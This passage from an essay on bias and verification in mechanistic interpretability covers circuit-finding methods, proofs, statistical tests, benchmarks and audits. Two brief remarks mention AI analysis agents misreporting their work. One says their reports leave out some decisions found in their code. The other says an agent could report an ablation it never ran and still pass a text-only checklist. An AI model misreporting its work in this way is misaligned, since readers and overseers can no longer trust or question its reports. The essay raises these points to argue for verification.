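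*ForkSCOPE* identified 317 forks in 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by human teams, all on the soccer data. Only 17 forks were both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and contested (with analyses split substantially over what to do). The method used for standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. *ForkSCOPE* recovered at least ten of the eleven decision points in a codebook compiled by Bertran and colleagues. But 60% of the most frequently reached points had no counterpart in the codebook, including several that more than half the analyses reached.

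Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the accompanying report. When an agent summarizes its own work, readers who rely on the summary can't question the choices it leaves out.

The list of forks also depends on the tool that recovers it. Ten repetitions of the final grouping stage, five on each of two fixed sets of options, gave between 281 and 317 forks. Switching the model that read the code roughly doubled the estimated rate of unmentioned decisions. The common forks varied much less. In one complete build, at least a quarter of the analyses reached each of 18 forks, and all 18 reappeared in a second build. *ForkSCOPE* is therefore more reliable for finding the main choices than for counting all of them. So far it has been tried on only one question.

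### From regressions to circuits

Interpretability agents also see each result before they choose the next experiment, like the agents that diverged in Miao and colleagues' study. Their instructions can name the hypothesis to test. Choosing between stocks and flows resembles choosing an ablation, because people defend each option, the choice can reverse the conclusion, and a reader may not notice it.

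The main difference is that an agent can run new experiments on a neural network but not on a completed survey. It can't go back to the 1990s to test whether immigration caused a change in attitudes, but it can test whether a head copies names by writing new prompts and patching the head. Wrong beliefs about a network should therefore be easier to refute, but this helps only if the agent accepts the refutation. If ablating a head changes nothing, a backup head may have taken over, which is as legitimate an explanation as differences between countries were for the negative slope. An agent that expected the head to matter would have a reason to search for backups, while one that expected it to be irrelevant could stop there.

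None of the four experiments gave agents opposing beliefs about a circuit, so the size of the effect in interpretability is unknown. The same design would be easy to apply there. One group of agents could start out believing that a certain head copies names, and another that it only tracks position, with the same model, tools and budget. A network with scrambled weights could serve the same purpose as the shuffled immigration data. Because the mechanisms in InterpBench's small models are known, testing on them would also show which group's belief had led it to a wrong conclusion, which the immigration data can't show.

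## Proofs, statistical tests and audits

A biased analyst, human or AI, does less damage if other people can check the finished circuit with a method that leaves little room for opinion. Researchers have tried mathematical proofs, statistical tests, shared benchmarks and audits. All of these can expose a bad circuit, but someone has to choose the settings for each one.

### Circuits with a guarantee

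A faithfulness score covers only the inputs that somebody ran. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably match the full network on every input in a region. They begin with a few sample images, and the region contains every image whose pixels each lie within ε of a sample's. A circuit C passes if

$$\left|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

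Here f_G(z) is the full network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output when everything outside it is fixed at a value such as zero, and δ is the tolerance. For image classifiers, the output compared is usually the logit for the correct class.

To prove the bound, they attach a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. A *verifier*, a program that calculates how far a network's outputs can move, checks that the gap between their outputs never exceeds δ. Like ACDC, the search starts with the whole network, but it discards a neuron only when the verifier can still prove the bound without it.

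*Robustness* is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance across the whole region. It has to be 100% for this method, because the full network matches itself exactly and the search never takes a step that the verifier can't prove. These are the average results for a small classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons and ε at 0.01. The ordinary search checks only the sample images:

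| Tolerance δ | Neurons, ordinary search | Robustness | Neurons, proof-based search | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 15.6% | 22.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% |
| 3 | 9.4 | 34.0% | 12.3 | 100% |

The ordinary circuits are only two or three neurons smaller, yet most of them exceed the tolerance somewhere in the region, which is a strong argument for proofs. But someone who wants to know which neurons recognise a digit will get about 22 or about 12, depending on the tolerance, and both answers will have a valid proof.

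Circuit size also depends on the region and the output measure. With δ at 2, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 enlarges the average circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8. With ε at 0.01, requiring every logit to stay within 4 of the original gives 28.1 neurons, while requiring only that the winning digit keep half its lead over the runner-up gives 12.0. Robustness is 100% in every case.

Under the usual measure, a circuit can pass even when it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that for an image of a 3, the full network gives "3" a logit of 8 and "5" a logit of 7, while the circuit gives them 6.5 and 9. The circuit classifies the image as a 5, but it passes at a tolerance of 2 because only the correct digit's logit counts, and that differs by 1.5. Each circuit also comes from just three images of one digit, so the choice of images matters, as the choice of prompts does for a language model.

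Proof removes the need to choose an arbitrary replacement value for ablation. Instead of setting the components outside the circuit to zero or to their means, Hadad and colleagues can have the verifier check every value those components could take on a chosen region of inputs. For the digit classifier, this gave circuits of 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 from zero ablation and 19.2 from mean ablation. Fewer than 60% of the circuits from either ablation method stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. The researcher still has to choose the region of inputs.

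They can also prove, under certain conditions, that removing any group of components from a circuit would break the guarantee. More than one circuit may have this property. In the paper's toy example, six components together output x₂. One computes x₂ by itself, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last always outputs zero. Combining either x₁ component with either x₁ XOR x₂ component also gives x₂, so five circuits have the property. The single-component circuit shares no components with the other four.

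Scale also limits the proof-based search. It took about ten minutes per circuit on the digit classifier, while the ordinary search took a third of a second, and GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as that classifier.

### Testing circuits against random ones

Statistical tests take little enough compute to run on language models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claim that a circuit performs a task into hypotheses that data can refute. Their three strict tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, contains all of it, and includes nothing unnecessary.

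For *equivalence*, they score the circuit and the full model on each prompt and count how often the circuit does better. If s(C) and s(M) are the two scores, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\Pr[s(C) > s(M)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le 0.1$$

so the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time. For *independence*, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores still rise and fall with the full model's. If they do, the circuit has left some relevant information behind.

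The *minimality* test compares each edge in a circuit with edges assumed to be useless. It adds a random path from input to output and measures the effect of removing one of that path's edges. Removing any edge from the real circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals do. This comparison replaces ACDC's arbitrary threshold, but someone must still choose the 90% figure and how to draw the random paths.

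They tested six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| tracr, reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, because the paper's main results list it as minimal but its appendix contradicts them. Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, would not make the circuit less faithful.

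The failures on equivalence are less informative, because the test counts how often the circuit's logit difference exceeds the full model's and ignores the size of the gap. If the full model's logit difference is always 4 and the circuit's is always 3.99, the circuit fails. A circuit with a logit difference of 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would pass.

A circuit can also pass because there is too little data. The equivalence and independence tests take the desirable property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes when the researcher fails to find evidence against that property. Suppose a circuit's true win rate is 30%. On 10 prompts it might win three, which is compatible with a rate of 40%, and so pass, but on 200 prompts it would win about 60 and fail. A researcher who wanted a pass could therefore use fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how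 often these tests miss a real fault.

Their more flexible tests compare the candidate circuit with a *reference distribution* of random circuits. They build each random circuit by adding random paths until it reaches a chosen size, draw 100 of them, and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. The candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than over 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model, so they are far from arbitrary selections of edges.

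But the choice of reference distribution can change a test's verdict. Removing the docstring circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model, but not more than removing random circuits that could include the docstring circuit's own edges. The ablation method also affects the results. When signals from corrupted prompts replaced the removed ones, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation.

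Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse the tests through *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired p-value.

### Fixing the settings for everyone

A benchmark prevents much of this by fixing settings that the researcher would otherwise choose. MIB fixes the prompts, the corrupted prompt paired with each one, and the measure. Mueller and colleagues also keep a private test set, in which the IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Tuning a method to quirks of the public sentences therefore gives a researcher little benefit.

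Results can also go against what many in the field hoped. In MIB's models, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating a concept, despite the work put into training the autoencoders and labelling their features.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they report two scores. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the model's edges, the scores are

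$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD penalises any departure from the full model. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at almost every size, while another's have 1.3 because they omit components that work against the right answer. The second method scores better on CPR (about 1.3 against 1), but the first scores better on CMD (about 0 against 0.3, where lower is better). Publishing both scores lets readers see that the ranking depends on the choice of metric.

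Averaging over circuit size avoids the need to pick a threshold, but it involves a less visible choice about how to weight the sizes. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges get 90% of the weight, and circuits with less than a twentieth get only 5%. The IOI circuit that researchers found by hand has about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. A method could therefore be excellent at finding circuits small enough for people to read and gain very little on the leaderboard.

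When everyone uses the same standard, it can be hard to notice that the standard is a choice. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference throughout, and they acknowledge that no measure is perfect and that the measure helps define the task. In the 2025 competition built on MIB, which Arad and colleagues describe, every team in the circuit track worked towards the same kind of score. If two entries agree on a circuit, we learn that they agree under this measure and these corrupted prompts, but not whether they would agree under others, because nobody on the leaderboard varies either.

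Small models with known mechanisms provide a check that doesn't depend on agreement. InterpBench has 86 of them, and MIB adds one that its developers trained to perform IOI. A method that misses these circuits is demonstrably faulty, even if it matches everyone's expectations elsewhere. Finding them is weaker evidence that a method works, because people designed the mechanisms, which are unlikely to be as diffuse as those in a real language model may be.

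### Two explanations of the same network

When published explanations conflict, someone has to examine the work behind them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) base their case for audits on a dispute about small networks that combine two reorderings of a set of objects into one. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such a network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and concluded that the neurons instead sort reorderings into groups, such as all those that send one particular object to one particular place.

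*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together. In this paper's account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, which explains both earlier observations.

They tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. For each one, they wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. Across 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. The explanation based on groups gave no guarantee for any of them.

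That comparison isn't neutral, because the team behind the new explanation also wrote the program for its rival. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pessimistic assumptions about the rival may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement. But the method also exposed exceptions to their own explanation. When they inspected the networks for which their guarantee failed, they found that many departed from it. They also repeated Stander's ablation-style experiments on a network that the group explanation could not fit, and the results still favoured that explanation.

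Lan and colleagues attribute the original dispute to inconsistent methods, which made the two studies incomparable. That seems wrong, since Stander's team had copied the earlier setup. Standard settings would not have prevented the dispute, because both teams had found part of the mechanism and mistaken it for the whole.

### What an auditor would check

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit in a paper. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Another tool would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it and warn readers if one of those fails. The proposal depends on attracting users, and the platform doesn't have any yet.

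They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results and find no problem with the corrupted prompts, but the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

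For example, suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 30% to 45% and that of "non-urgent" from 20% to 30%, while unrelated words become less likely. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "urgent" is still 1.5 times as likely as "non-urgent", so the logit difference is unchanged.

The auditors reject the claim and ask for a new study based on logits or KL divergence. This advice is sensible, but ACDC's results on IOI differed sharply between those two measures, so even if a study followed it, the result could still depend on which measure the researchers preferred.

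Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation for evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of IOI passed eight, but lacked evidence of testing several random seeds and of exploring ties between edges. The tool reads only the text, so an agent that reports an ablation it never ran could pass. MechEvalAgent is more likely to catch this because it reruns the project's code. Lan and colleagues suggest running code too, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

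### When someone wants a particular answer

Suppose a researcher hopes to show that a certain neuron belongs to a circuit. The methods leave different amounts of room for this, and they also differ in how they handle variation that favours nobody:

| Method | Room for a wished-for result | Arbitrary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Tolerance, region and output measure | None inside the region, but other sample images can give another circuit |
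| Statistical test | Reference circuits, ablation and number of prompts | The p-value covers chance in the sample, but not other runs of the search |
| Benchmark | Which benchmark to enter and which score to quote | Large test sets steady the score, but not the list of edges |
| Audit | Whatever the auditors can't see | New seeds and prompts reveal it |

A proof is the most certain of these methods, but it gives little protection against directional bias. A researcher can lower the tolerance until the neuron appears, and the final proof will still be valid. An auditor who checked only that proof would find nothing wrong, but one with a record of every run would see the earlier tolerances. An audit is therefore most useful against directional bias when researchers can't discard runs whose results they didn't want.

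Researchers could prevent this kind of steering by setting the tolerance, region and reference circuits before the search. They can also rerun the search on resampled data, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, and report results over a range of settings. Mahale's criterion for filing a statement requires results over such a range, and Hadad and colleagues reported theirs over a range of tolerances.
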